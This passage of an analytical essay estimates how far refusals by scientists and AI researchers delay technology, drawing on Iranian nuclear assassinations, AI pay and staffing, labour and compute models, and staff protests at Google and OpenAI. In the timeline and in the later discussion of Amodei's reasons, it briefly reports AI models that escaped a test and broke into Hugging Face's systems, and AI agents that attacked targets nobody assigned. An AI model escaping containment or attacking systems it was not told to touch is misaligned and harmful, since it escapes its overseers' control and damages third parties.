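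Unlike scientists who die, those who refuse can still join a rival laboratory, advise a successor or change their minds, as Bethe did about the hydrogen bomb. A refuser who moves to a competitor may therefore delay the technology far less than a death would. But refusers can also persuade colleagues or a government, and figures based on deaths leave out any delay this causes.

Refusers can usually give notice, but it is unclear how much this helps. About half of the 452 life scientists died after a long illness, which gave them and their colleagues time to prepare. Their subfields changed in broadly the same way as those of the scientists who died suddenly. However, this comparison is about how many outsiders moved into the subfields, and a planned handover would probably matter more for the scientist's own team.

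The largest effects come from the loss of people who were unusually central. The 452 scientists belonged to an elite of about 5% of American academic life scientists, and a typical one had published more than a hundred articles. Some refusers, such as Bethe, were certainly stars, but a newly qualified chemist like George in Bernard Williams's example was not. Applying the figures for stars to every refusal would greatly exaggerate the delay.

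### The killing of Iranian nuclear scientists

Iran's nuclear programme has lost scientists to assassination, including some who had worked on weapons. Attackers killed four scientists and engineers between 2010 and 2012, and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom many regarded as the programme's architect, in November 2020. Many people blame Israel for these attacks.

Iran kept expanding its uranium enrichment after the early killings, until it accepted limits in an interim agreement in November 2013. Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20%, well above the level that most power reactors use. Iran began enriching to that level in January 2021. His death may have set back work on weapon design, but it also gave supporters of faster enrichment a political opportunity, which a researcher's refusal would be unlikely to do.

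Israel killed far more scientists in June 2025, during a twelve-day war in which it and the United States also bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Israel's military named eleven of them. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* (2025) puts the total at almost 20 and says many of their relatives died too. The dead included the theoretical physicist Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi and Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. In an article published by Georgia Tech, two political scientists described the dead experts as potential successors to Fakhrizadeh.

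The institute, a private research group in Washington, judged the deaths a real loss to the weapons effort. The Washington Free Beacon's *'This Time the Israeli Effort Is Different'* quotes the institute's reasoning that few people are likely to have known how all the parts were meant to work together, because the programme was so secretive. This is plausible and resembles what weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi about their own work, but it is an inference from how secret programmes usually operate. Nobody outside Iran has shown that a particular task stopped because the person doing it died.

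Official estimates cover the whole programme and do not isolate the effect of the killings. According to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, a classified American military intelligence report said the American strikes had set the programme back by "maybe a few months". Officials familiar with the matter said the enriched uranium had survived and the centrifuges used to enrich it were largely intact. President Trump rejected the estimate and insisted the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* points out that people on different sides were often answering different questions. Rebuilding the whole programme could take years, while making one weapon from surviving material might take far less.

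It is also unclear what the killings could have delayed. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* notes that in March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not ordered one. The deaths may have lengthened the time Iran would need to build a weapon after such an order, but without an order there was no schedule against which to measure a delay.

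Even with a schedule, the effect of the deaths would be almost impossible to separate from everything else that happened that month. According to Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*, Israel also struck two universities and the headquarters of an agency involved in nuclear research, where the basement may have held a copy of the programme's archive. Israel also threatened on social media to kill any scientist who resumed weapons work. A calculation could now be late because the physicist who used to do it is dead, because the files burned, or because a living physicist is too frightened to go to work. Waldinger could separate the effect of losing people from that of losing buildings because some German departments had lost only one or the other, whereas Iran's single programme lost both at once.

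The earlier killings are almost as hard to interpret, because they came during years of tightening sanctions and sabotage, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges.

Renewed American and Israeli bombing in 2026 has made the effect of the deaths even harder to measure. In August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that key sites were badly damaged, but that Iran might still have enough enriched uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing. In November the Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai told Cohen (2026), in *The threat from Isfahan*, that the strikes had delayed the programme significantly but that Iran could rebuild it. The Hebrew version of the interview adds that Iran still had the knowledge, the staff and much of the equipment, and that another strike might only delay the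 programme. Asculai warned that without inspections, outsiders could not tell how much work was going on.

Asculai may be right that Iran still has the staff, and the institute may also be right that the deaths were a real loss. A nuclear programme employs many people to enrich uranium and run its plants, and far fewer to design a weapon. The killings could have badly damaged the small design group while leaving Iran with more than enough people to rebuild the rest of the programme.

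## How scarce frontier AI researchers are

Frontier AI companies employ thousands of people and pay a few of them more than almost any other employer would. If those few are as hard to replace as their pay suggests, a modest number of refusals could slow AI development considerably. But their pay may be high for other reasons. Refusals may also have less effect because rival laboratories are close behind one another and AI models now do part of the research.

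### Pay and poaching

In July 2025, news reports said Meta was offering top researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million to join a new laboratory. 宁明亮Seerning (2026) compares the companies' statements in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that Meta was making offers, and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the sums cheap for the value such people create. Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of payment.

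Google paid over $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer and part of his start-up's team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design ChatGPT is based on. He left for OpenAI in June 2026. Two days later John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work at Google on predicting protein structures, announced that he was going to Anthropic.

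Average pay is also very high. OpenAI's British arm spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, mostly in salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 each per month on average (Hale, 2026, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*). These averages include staff who do no research, and the cost of share awards depends partly on the company's valuation.

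A company may pay someone a fortune even though it could manage without them. 钛媒体's *全网吹爆Noam加盟，但OpenAI的亏损账单又厚了一页* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, including $10.59 billion for computing power rented from Microsoft. A researcher who could get 1% more out of it would be worth about $106 million a year. But 1% of a year's progress is less than four days, so OpenAI could sensibly pay $100 million to someone whose absence would delay it by only a few days.

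Competition can raise researchers' pay further. Seerning argues that companies base their offers on what they would lose if a rival hired the researcher, so pay is highest for whoever can relieve the tightest current bottleneck, and it falls when the bottleneck moves. Meta was bidding against its rivals, so its offers are weak evidence that the technology would arrive later without the researchers it tried to hire.

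Researchers also change jobs often. Seerning cites figures from People in AI, which counted 778 research scientists joining Meta within a year and 785 leaving. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%, and the median researcher had been there for 0.8 years. Growth explains much of that short tenure, since if a staff of 100 becomes 250 within a year, at least 150 of them are in their first year. Still, Anthropic was building some of the world's best models with a research staff who were mostly new to the company. New nuclear weapon designers needed about five years to become useful. The comparison isn't quite fair, because many of Anthropic's recruits had probably learned the job at other AI companies, but the short tenures suggest that an experienced recruit can be useful within months.

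Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* points out that research depends on trust and stable teams, and that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the colleagues who stay.

### Counts and anecdotes

The best-known estimate of how many people can build a leading AI model comes from a single conversation. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, written in early 2025, a venture capitalist recalls an accomplished technologist saying that "maybe 100 people in the world" knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The venture capitalist adds that the number had since grown, but that very few people could extend the frontier. The essay doesn't name the technologist or any of the 100 people.

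Other estimates are just as informal. A headhunter cited in 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* said that only 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. The head of recruitment at Cursor, which makes programming tools, said the company starts its searches by assuming that only 50 people in the world can do a particular job well, according to IT之家's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026). Cursor uses this assumption to find candidates, so it is weak evidence of how many people could do the job adequately.

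These numbers can't all describe the same group, since one puts 200 experts in China alone and another puts 100 in the whole world. The people quoted may also have reasons to make talent sound rare. A headhunter benefits when employers believe that candidates are hard to find, and the venture capitalist was arguing that AI staff have more power than they realise. The closest thing to a count is a list that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, drew up in 2024 when it began recruiting leading researchers in earnest. One of its recruiters told 智能涌现 that the list had a few hundred names.

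The group might be small because people learn to run a very large training run by taking part in one, and only a few companies have enough chips. The same Chinese report describes what they learn as a recipe, which includes the size of the model, the mix of data, the order of the training stages and many small tricks. Much of this is tacit knowledge, learned from failed experiments. But recipes spread when people change jobs. ByteDance hired Zhou Chang from Alibaba in 2024 and then made rapid progress on models that handle images and video. Some candidates also describe their current team's methods in job interviews. A researcher who leaves AI altogether may therefore know a recipe that several rivals already have.

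Wei Xiaokang, who used to run hiring at the Chinese companies ByteDance and Meituan, thinks the shortage of AI staff is now confined to the very top. In 凤凰网's *前字节、美团招聘负责人：给顶尖大模型人才开1亿元年薪“不贵* (2026), Wei says that geniuses who can open up new directions are always scarce, but that there are already more people in the top 100 for building large general-purpose models than the market needs. Some graduates with papers at leading conferences and internships at top laboratories could hardly get interviews in 2026. Wei still considers 100 million yuan a year, about $14 million, a reasonable salary for the best, because training costs tens of billions of yuan.

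The surplus in China has as much to do with falling demand as with growing supply. Only about a dozen Chinese companies can still sustain heavy spending on pretraining, a recruiter says in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Whatever the cause, a company that has just lost staff can quickly fill all but its most senior posts if qualified people are looking for work.

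### Thousands of staff and rivals months behind

Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees in 2023, and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. By June 2026 Anthropic had roughly 5,000, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, though other estimates are half that. In the same year OpenAI had roughly 4,500 and Google DeepMind roughly 6,000. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that frontier laboratories' staff doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. A company growing that fast adds 1% to its staff every three to five days, so if it had 5,000 employees and lost 50, it could return to its previous size within a week.

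However, headcounts include sales, legal and office staff, and don't show who does the difficult work. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers listed separately. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists the number of researchers among the figures companies could report fairly easily.

The gaps between laboratories are better evidence. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. This was five points above the previous record, set by an OpenAI model. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is about four months of progress. Little more than a week after Fable's release, Epoch reported that a newer OpenAI model had roughly tied with it. If every researcher at the leading company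 had resigned that month, another company would probably have reached the same level within a few months at most.

This closeness between rivals limits the delay that refusals at one company can cause, but it is weaker evidence that researchers are plentiful. Rivals may keep up because the same few hundred people move between them and take their methods along. If so, losing every researcher at one company would delay the technology by a few months, but it could be delayed much longer if those few hundred people left all the companies.

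### Researchers and computing power

Researchers told Forethought in March 2024 that experiments would be the main constraint at a company with 900 times as much skilled labour. The five interviewees thought progress there might be two to twenty times faster, and one said that experiments were already waiting for computing power. If progress responded to labour with a constant elasticity, their estimates would imply an elasticity between 0.10 and 0.44, below the 0.5 in the earlier worked example. But a company that would gain little from extra researchers could still be badly hurt by losing the ones it has.

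Economists can estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, σ, from how companies respond to prices. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in researchers' pay relative to the price of computing power leads a cost-minimising company to use 2% more computing power per researcher. If σ is 0, the company needs researchers and computing power in a fixed ratio, like drivers and buses.

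Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* bases both its estimates of σ, 2.58 and roughly zero, on 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over those years, and the companies used so much more of it that labour's share of their spending fell, which produces the estimate of 2.58. But the largest models also grew, so the price of a full-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Counting experiments instead of raw computing power therefore lowers σ to about zero. The exact figure is slightly negative, which is impossible in the paper's model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

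Suppose a laboratory starts with its two inputs in balance and gives them equal weight. Its research effort is then

R = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is computing power, or the number of full-scale experiments, and L is researchers. Both start at 1. To halve the researchers, set L to ½ and leave K alone. With σ at 2.58, the exponent inside the brackets is 0.61, the bracket comes to 0.83, and R falls to 0.73, a loss of 27%. As σ approaches zero, R becomes whichever input is smaller, so it falls by 50%. The middle rows of the table use estimates that Whitfill and Wu got from the raw computing power version when they changed the data.

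| Estimate of σ | Half as many researchers | Twice as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58, raw computing power | −27% | +47% |
| 1.49, only years since 2020 | −28% | +44% |
| 0.89, computing power priced differently | −30% | +40% |
| About 0, number of experiments | −50% | No change |

How much refusal slows progress depends mainly on whether σ is close to zero. It makes little difference whether σ is 2.58 or 0.89. The last row also shows how a company could lose half its progress if half its researchers left, even if Forethought's interviewees are right that extra labour would add little.

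The 50% loss assumes that the laboratory starts with exactly as many researchers as its experiments can keep busy. If it has more, losing some may not reduce research effort at first. Suppose σ is zero and the laboratory has 20% more researchers than it needs. It could then lose a sixth of them without losing any research effort, and losing half would reduce research effort by 40%. However, companies probably don't keep many expensive people idle for long, and researchers waiting for chips can still improve the design of the next experiment.

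Equal weights probably exaggerate the importance of researchers. Computing power from Microsoft made up 55% of OpenAI's research and development costs in 2025, so researchers accounted for at most 45%. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers account for a third of the cost of training models. With that weight and a σ of 2.58, halving the number of researchers would reduce research effort by 18% instead of 27%.

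Neither estimate of σ is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had total headcounts, not numbers of researchers. They also assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not matter much, but Whitfill and Wu warn that if the ratio changed a lot over time, there could be large errors in the experiments version, which has the more alarming result for a company losing staff.

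Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and propose better tests. In one, a company would randomly vary how many researchers and how much computing power each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. Because this would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of human labour or, cheaper still, surveying research managers. But AI agents are a poor substitute for the leading researchers, whose work is the hardest to automate. A survey about refusal would also have to ask what would happen with half as many researchers, since managers who expect no benefit from doubling the number may still expect halving it to do serious harm.

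### What 100 departures would cost

The models above treat all researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that such models imply enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If no number of students could, counting the researchers who refuse is a poor way to estimate what a company loses when they include its best people.

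The delay formula can allow for unequal researchers through s, the leavers' share of the useful labour. Applying it to the 100 strongest researchers requires several assumptions:

- The frontier companies have 5,000 researchers between them, about a third of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
- All 100 leave at once and stay out of the field.
- Each post is empty for six months. Someone from outside the frontier companies then fills it and is 70% as productive as the leaver for the rest of the year.
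- Progress responds to labour with an elasticity of 0.5.

The companies then lose 65% of the leavers' work over the year. The table shows the delay for three ways the work might be divided, and for a worse case in which nobody fills the posts and progress falls in proportion to labour.

| How researchers' contributions differ | Share of the work done by the top 100 | Delay | Delay in the worse case |
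|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes equally | 2% | 2 days | 7 days |
| The top fifth do four-fifths, and are equal among themselves | 8% | 10 days | 4 weeks |
| The top fifth do four-fifths, and the same split repeats within every top fifth | 58% | 11 weeks | 7 months |

The last row is too extreme to believe, because it would make one person responsible for 31% of frontier research. The second row is probably too equal, since it treats the best researcher in the world as no better than the thousandth best. If the other assumptions hold, a delay of ten days to a few weeks seems most likely. It could be longer if the departures led to others, which Axios notes can happen when a prominent researcher leaves.

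Someone who answered Coelho's question about how many departures would halve AI progress gave a much more dramatic figure, guessing that 25 to 1,000 would be enough, and most likely 25 to 250. They called this an "uninformed Fermi estimate", a rough calculation from guessed quantities, and said they had no relevant knowledge and were poorly calibrated. They assumed that the three big American laboratories would soon have 25,000 staff and that the top 1%, or 250 people, contributed far more than the rest.

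With an elasticity of 0.5, progress would halve only if companies lost 75% of the year's labour. If they replaced people as assumed above, they would lose 65% even if every researcher left. If progress instead falls in proportion to labour, losing half the labour would be enough. Without replacements, that would take 2,500 departures if everyone contributes equally, 625 under the second pattern, and 34 under the third. With replacements, it would take about 3,850, 960 and 750 respectively. The low end of the guess therefore requires an extremely unequal division of work, no bottleneck other than researchers, and no replacements, although Coelho's question allowed companies to hire.

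ChinaTechNews reports that more than a hundred senior people left China's largest technology companies within a year, including nearly 70 from Seed, ByteDance's main AI research team. But about 30 of the people who left Seed joined Tencent, a direct competitor, and others went to start-ups or to companies that apply AI. Most of them stayed in the industry, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if a hundred people refused to work on frontier AI at all. It does suggest that a large company can lose dozens of senior researchers without having to close its laboratory.

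### When AI does part of the research

All these estimates depend on how much research people still do, and that is changing quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is uncertain. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

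AI tools can hide the effect of departures. In reports collected by Cunningham and colleagues, technical staff estimate that AI makes them between 1.4 and 4 times as productive. If a laboratory's researchers became twice as productive in a year, it could lose half of them and still work as fast as it had the year before. The departures would still delay its work, because it would have been faster if those researchers had stayed.

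Whether automation makes researchers dispensable depends on what is left for them to do. Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks that AI can perform and tasks that only humans can, and treats the tasks as poor substitutes for one another. As long as some tasks need humans, research output has a ceiling proportional to the number of human researchers, however many copies of the AI a company runs.

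Suppose AI can do half of the tasks and supplies ten times as much labour as the human staff. With the elasticity between tasks that Tadepalli uses, 0.61, the laboratory produces about 4.3 times as much research as its staff would alone. But if a tenth of the staff leave, output still falls by about 8%, because the tasks that only humans can do limit the total. If AI can do 95% of the tasks, the multiple rises to 11, and losing a tenth of the staff reduces output by less than 1%. Researchers therefore remain nearly as important to the project under partial automation as before, but most become dispensable when automation is nearly complete. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which could limit progress in both cases.

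It also assumes that any researcher can do any of the human tasks, but most of the tasks left to humans are senior work. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Axios describes companies placing extraordinary value on the "tiny number of humans" who know how to direct automated research, since they can judge ideas, run enormous experiments and attract other good scientists. Wei expects AI to widen the gap in value between the best researchers and ordinary ones. A junior researcher who refuses to write experiment code in late 2026 may therefore cause almost no delay, while a refusal by one of the few people who choose the experiments could matter more than it would have two years earlier.

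Even the senior researchers may not keep this leverage for long. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's stock market filing as saying that AI that improves AI is the core of its business plan. Some researchers told Axios they worry about losing their bargaining power as AI takes over more of their work. If they are right, a refusal that would delay a company by weeks in 2026 might delay it by hours in 2029. However, companies can miss their targets, and the last few human tasks may be the hardest to automate.

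Chan and colleagues warn that automation could leave decisions about dangerous AI to a handful of people, with few checks on them inside or outside the company. If a company relied on thirty people to direct its research, ten refusals could seriously disrupt it. But it would need only ten willing replacements, and it could look for them among experienced researchers whose jobs AI had taken over.

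## What refusals by AI staff have changed so far

AI staff have publicly refused work since at least 2018, at first over military projects and later over concerns that advanced AI might be catastrophic. Several of these refusals changed what a company did, but it is much harder to find one that affected how soon a technology was developed.

### Project Maven and the work Google gave up

In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out vehicles and people in drone video. The military was recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google supplied some of the software. After its staff learned of this in early 2018, more than 3,000 signed a petition against the work, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019. A week later it published principles that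 ruled out AI for weapons.

Leaked emails showed that Google's managers had expected the work it gave up to grow from about $15 million to as much as $250 million a year. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles.

The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, who had nine months' notice because Google worked until its contract ended. Palantir, a data-analysis company that already served intelligence agencies, became the most important. Anduril, Amazon and Microsoft also worked on the programme. By February 2024 the US military was using Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and in May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract to almost $1.3 billion.

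Nobody has publicly traced a missed deadline to Google's exit from Project Maven. Google's engineers were among the best at image recognition, so the software may have been worse for a year or two without them. But the methods were widely published, the Pentagon had plenty of money, and several companies wanted the work. Maven is about as close as any real case comes to a refusal that changed only who did the work.

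Google's restraint lasted several years longer than the contract. In December 2022 Google and three other companies won a shared Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles, 80 months after making it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a colleague justified the change by arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on national security. In December 2025 the Pentagon made Google's Gemini models available to its staff on an internal platform. In April 2026 Google reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified work for any lawful purpose, although several hundred employees had asked it to refuse.

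Google's staff had less influence in 2026 than in 2018, perhaps because rivals were by then competing for the same military customers. Earlier that year, Anthropic had clashed with the Pentagon over the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Their talks broke down, and within a day OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. A customer that can replace an AI company that quickly is unlikely to be deterred by a few engineers resigning.

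### The boycott threat against KAIST

In April 2018, more than 50 university AI researchers from about 30 countries threatened to boycott the Korean institute KAIST, which had just opened a centre for military AI with Hanwha Systems, a defence company. The group, organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, said it would not visit KAIST, host its staff or collaborate with it until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The president replied almost at once that KAIST had no intention of developing such weapons, and the researchers called off the boycott within days.

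The boycotters did not work at the centre, so they threatened KAIST's standing rather than the centre's labour supply. KAIST could have hired other engineers, but it had no substitute for the international research community it published and exchanged students with. The Pentagon doesn't depend on scientists' good opinion in this way.

It is unclear whether the threat prevented anything. The centre stayed open, and if KAIST had never planned to build such weapons, as its president said, the promise did not change its plans.

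### How many would resign, and how many did

In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences what they would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of those who replied, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out to the media or online. Far more strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons (58%) than on military logistics (6%).

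There is no reliable count of how many people have since resigned for this reason, but few cases are public. Besides the dozen or so at Google, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware work for OpenAI's robots, resigned in March 2026 over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Google had about one resignation for every 250 petition signatures.

The 31% figure probably exaggerates how many would leave, because the question combined resigning with threatening to resign, which is much easier. Only 524 of the 3,030 researchers whom Zhang and colleagues contacted took part, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. If none of those who didn't reply would have resigned or threatened to, the share would be about 5%.

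But the small number of resignations does not prove that researchers were bluffing. Maven analysed video and did not choose targets by itself, so some people who would refuse to build an autonomous weapon may have been willing to work on Maven. Google also gave way within three months, before most of its staff had to decide whether to resign.

### The departures from OpenAI

Around the beginning of 2021, about a dozen people left OpenAI. They included Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, and several people who had built GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable language model. They disagreed with the company's direction, including its approach to safety, and founded Anthropic. OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than two years later, in November 2022.

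Their departure may have brought advanced AI closer. In the earlier model of independent teams, where each team alone would take ten years on average, adding a third team shortens the expected wait from five years to three years and four months. The real effect must have been smaller, because Anthropic drew some of its staff and money from companies already working on AI. But Anthropic also attracted billions of dollars from investors who wanted a rival to OpenAI, and by November 2026 its best model was at the frontier.

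Amodei accepts part of this criticism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that being ahead gives a company more power to raise the industry's standards but also accelerates the field. He believes Anthropic's safety methods and practices have reduced total risk by spreading to other companies, so he would not judge the departures of 2021 by delay alone.

One of Amodei's examples is a very mild form of refusal. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, turning down a job and giving the reason can influence an employer without reducing the number of people working in the field. However, he offers no figures, and the story makes his own company look good.

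Most of the departures in 2024 were from OpenAI's safety staff. In July 2023 the company had set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and had promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. In October, when Miles Brundage left, OpenAI also disbanded the team he led, which advised the company on preparing for highly capable AI.

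These losses did not visibly slow OpenAI's products. In September 2024 it released o1, the first of its models trained to reason at length before answering. The selection view predicts this, since the company lost many of the people most worried about its work but few of those building the next model. This does not show that their leaving made OpenAI less careful, because Leike's complaint was that the company had already stopped listening.

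Many who left kept working on advanced AI. Sutskever and Leike both signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, when Sutskever was running the company Safe Superintelligence and Leike had joined Anthropic. John Schulman, who took over OpenAI's alignment work after Leike, left for Anthropic within three months and by July 2026 was chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI company. Schulman had not resigned in protest, but the three careers show how easily competitors can gain the researchers a company loses.

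Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in April 2024 had a more definite result. He refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the press reported on these agreements in May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released former staff from the promise. This didn't delay any model, but it let people who left later speak more freely, and warnings from those who leave in protest might influence a government.

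### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months there. His job was to help make its models more capable. He had worked on pretraining for three years, mostly at OpenAI.

In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff had, but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because no one else would act responsibly. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he also wrote that executives expressed fear in private while trying to sound sensible in the press, and that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. He said he was leaving the industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he complained that the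 companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to race, not that it was fake.

Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he gave up his Anthropic shares two months before they would have vested, but still had shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but worried that it might later. His resignation was therefore evidence of fears inside the companies, but not of misconduct that outsiders could investigate.

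Several colleagues publicly backed Coxon while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's research on alignment, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who led another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees were, the more concerned they were, as Nolan reported. Marks and Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, both called Coxon's account broadly accurate.

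By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views. Leike's resignation in 2024 had drawn about six million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, which also came with a warning, about one million. Paddo thinks Coxon's post spread further because his colleagues' support turned one person's claim into something closer to a disclosure. Publicity also helped. The *Wall Street Journal* published an article quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the post, so he had evidently prepared it with the press. Lambert thinks the earlier incidents had already made people more receptive.

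Some people attacked Coxon personally, with false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic. Marcus (2026) defended him against these attacks in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Marcus thought Coxon could testify to what his colleagues believed, but that some of Coxon's warning was speculative and outside his expertise.

Four days after the resignation, Amodei called on the industry to slow how fast it improves its models. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. The next day, paddo reports, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But he did not adopt Coxon's remedy. He wrote in his essay that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

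Senator Ted Cruz called the posts "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to pause AI development, but he had started on it before Coxon resigned.

### What had already happened

People in the industry had been moving toward the call for a slowdown since July, so the order of events is not enough to credit Coxon with it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses that two of its models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
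| 28 July | Frontier AI staff publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| By early September | OpenAI and Anthropic have taken steps to pause some training while they investigate incidents |
| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist publishes an essay urging caution |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown, and the heads of three rival companies agree |
| 30 November | Amodei announces that Anthropic has delayed its next training run |

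*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that came out six weeks before Coxon resigned, asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, not for an immediate slowdown. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. Still, the letter's signatories included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In a statement that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI responded that the world might at some point need to pace AI development.

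Two days before Coxon's posts, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* links the debate inside OpenAI to the company's rapid progress and to the Hugging Face incident, after which OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models. But Nolan reported that on 28 August the company had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

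*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for Amodei's change of mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of AI agents at Hugging Face had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Both developments predate the resignation. The essay was probably also in preparation before 8 September, because it is long, it sets out a three-step plan, and the heads of rival companies endorsed it within hours.

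Amodei's explanation does not rule out some influence, because an executive has reasons not to credit a critic. Coxon's posts may have led Amodei to publish sooner or use stronger language, and may have made it easier for his rivals to agree. Coxon's most plausible effect was on what the public heard from people still at the companies. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in a reply to Coxon, and it would probably have received much less attention on its own.

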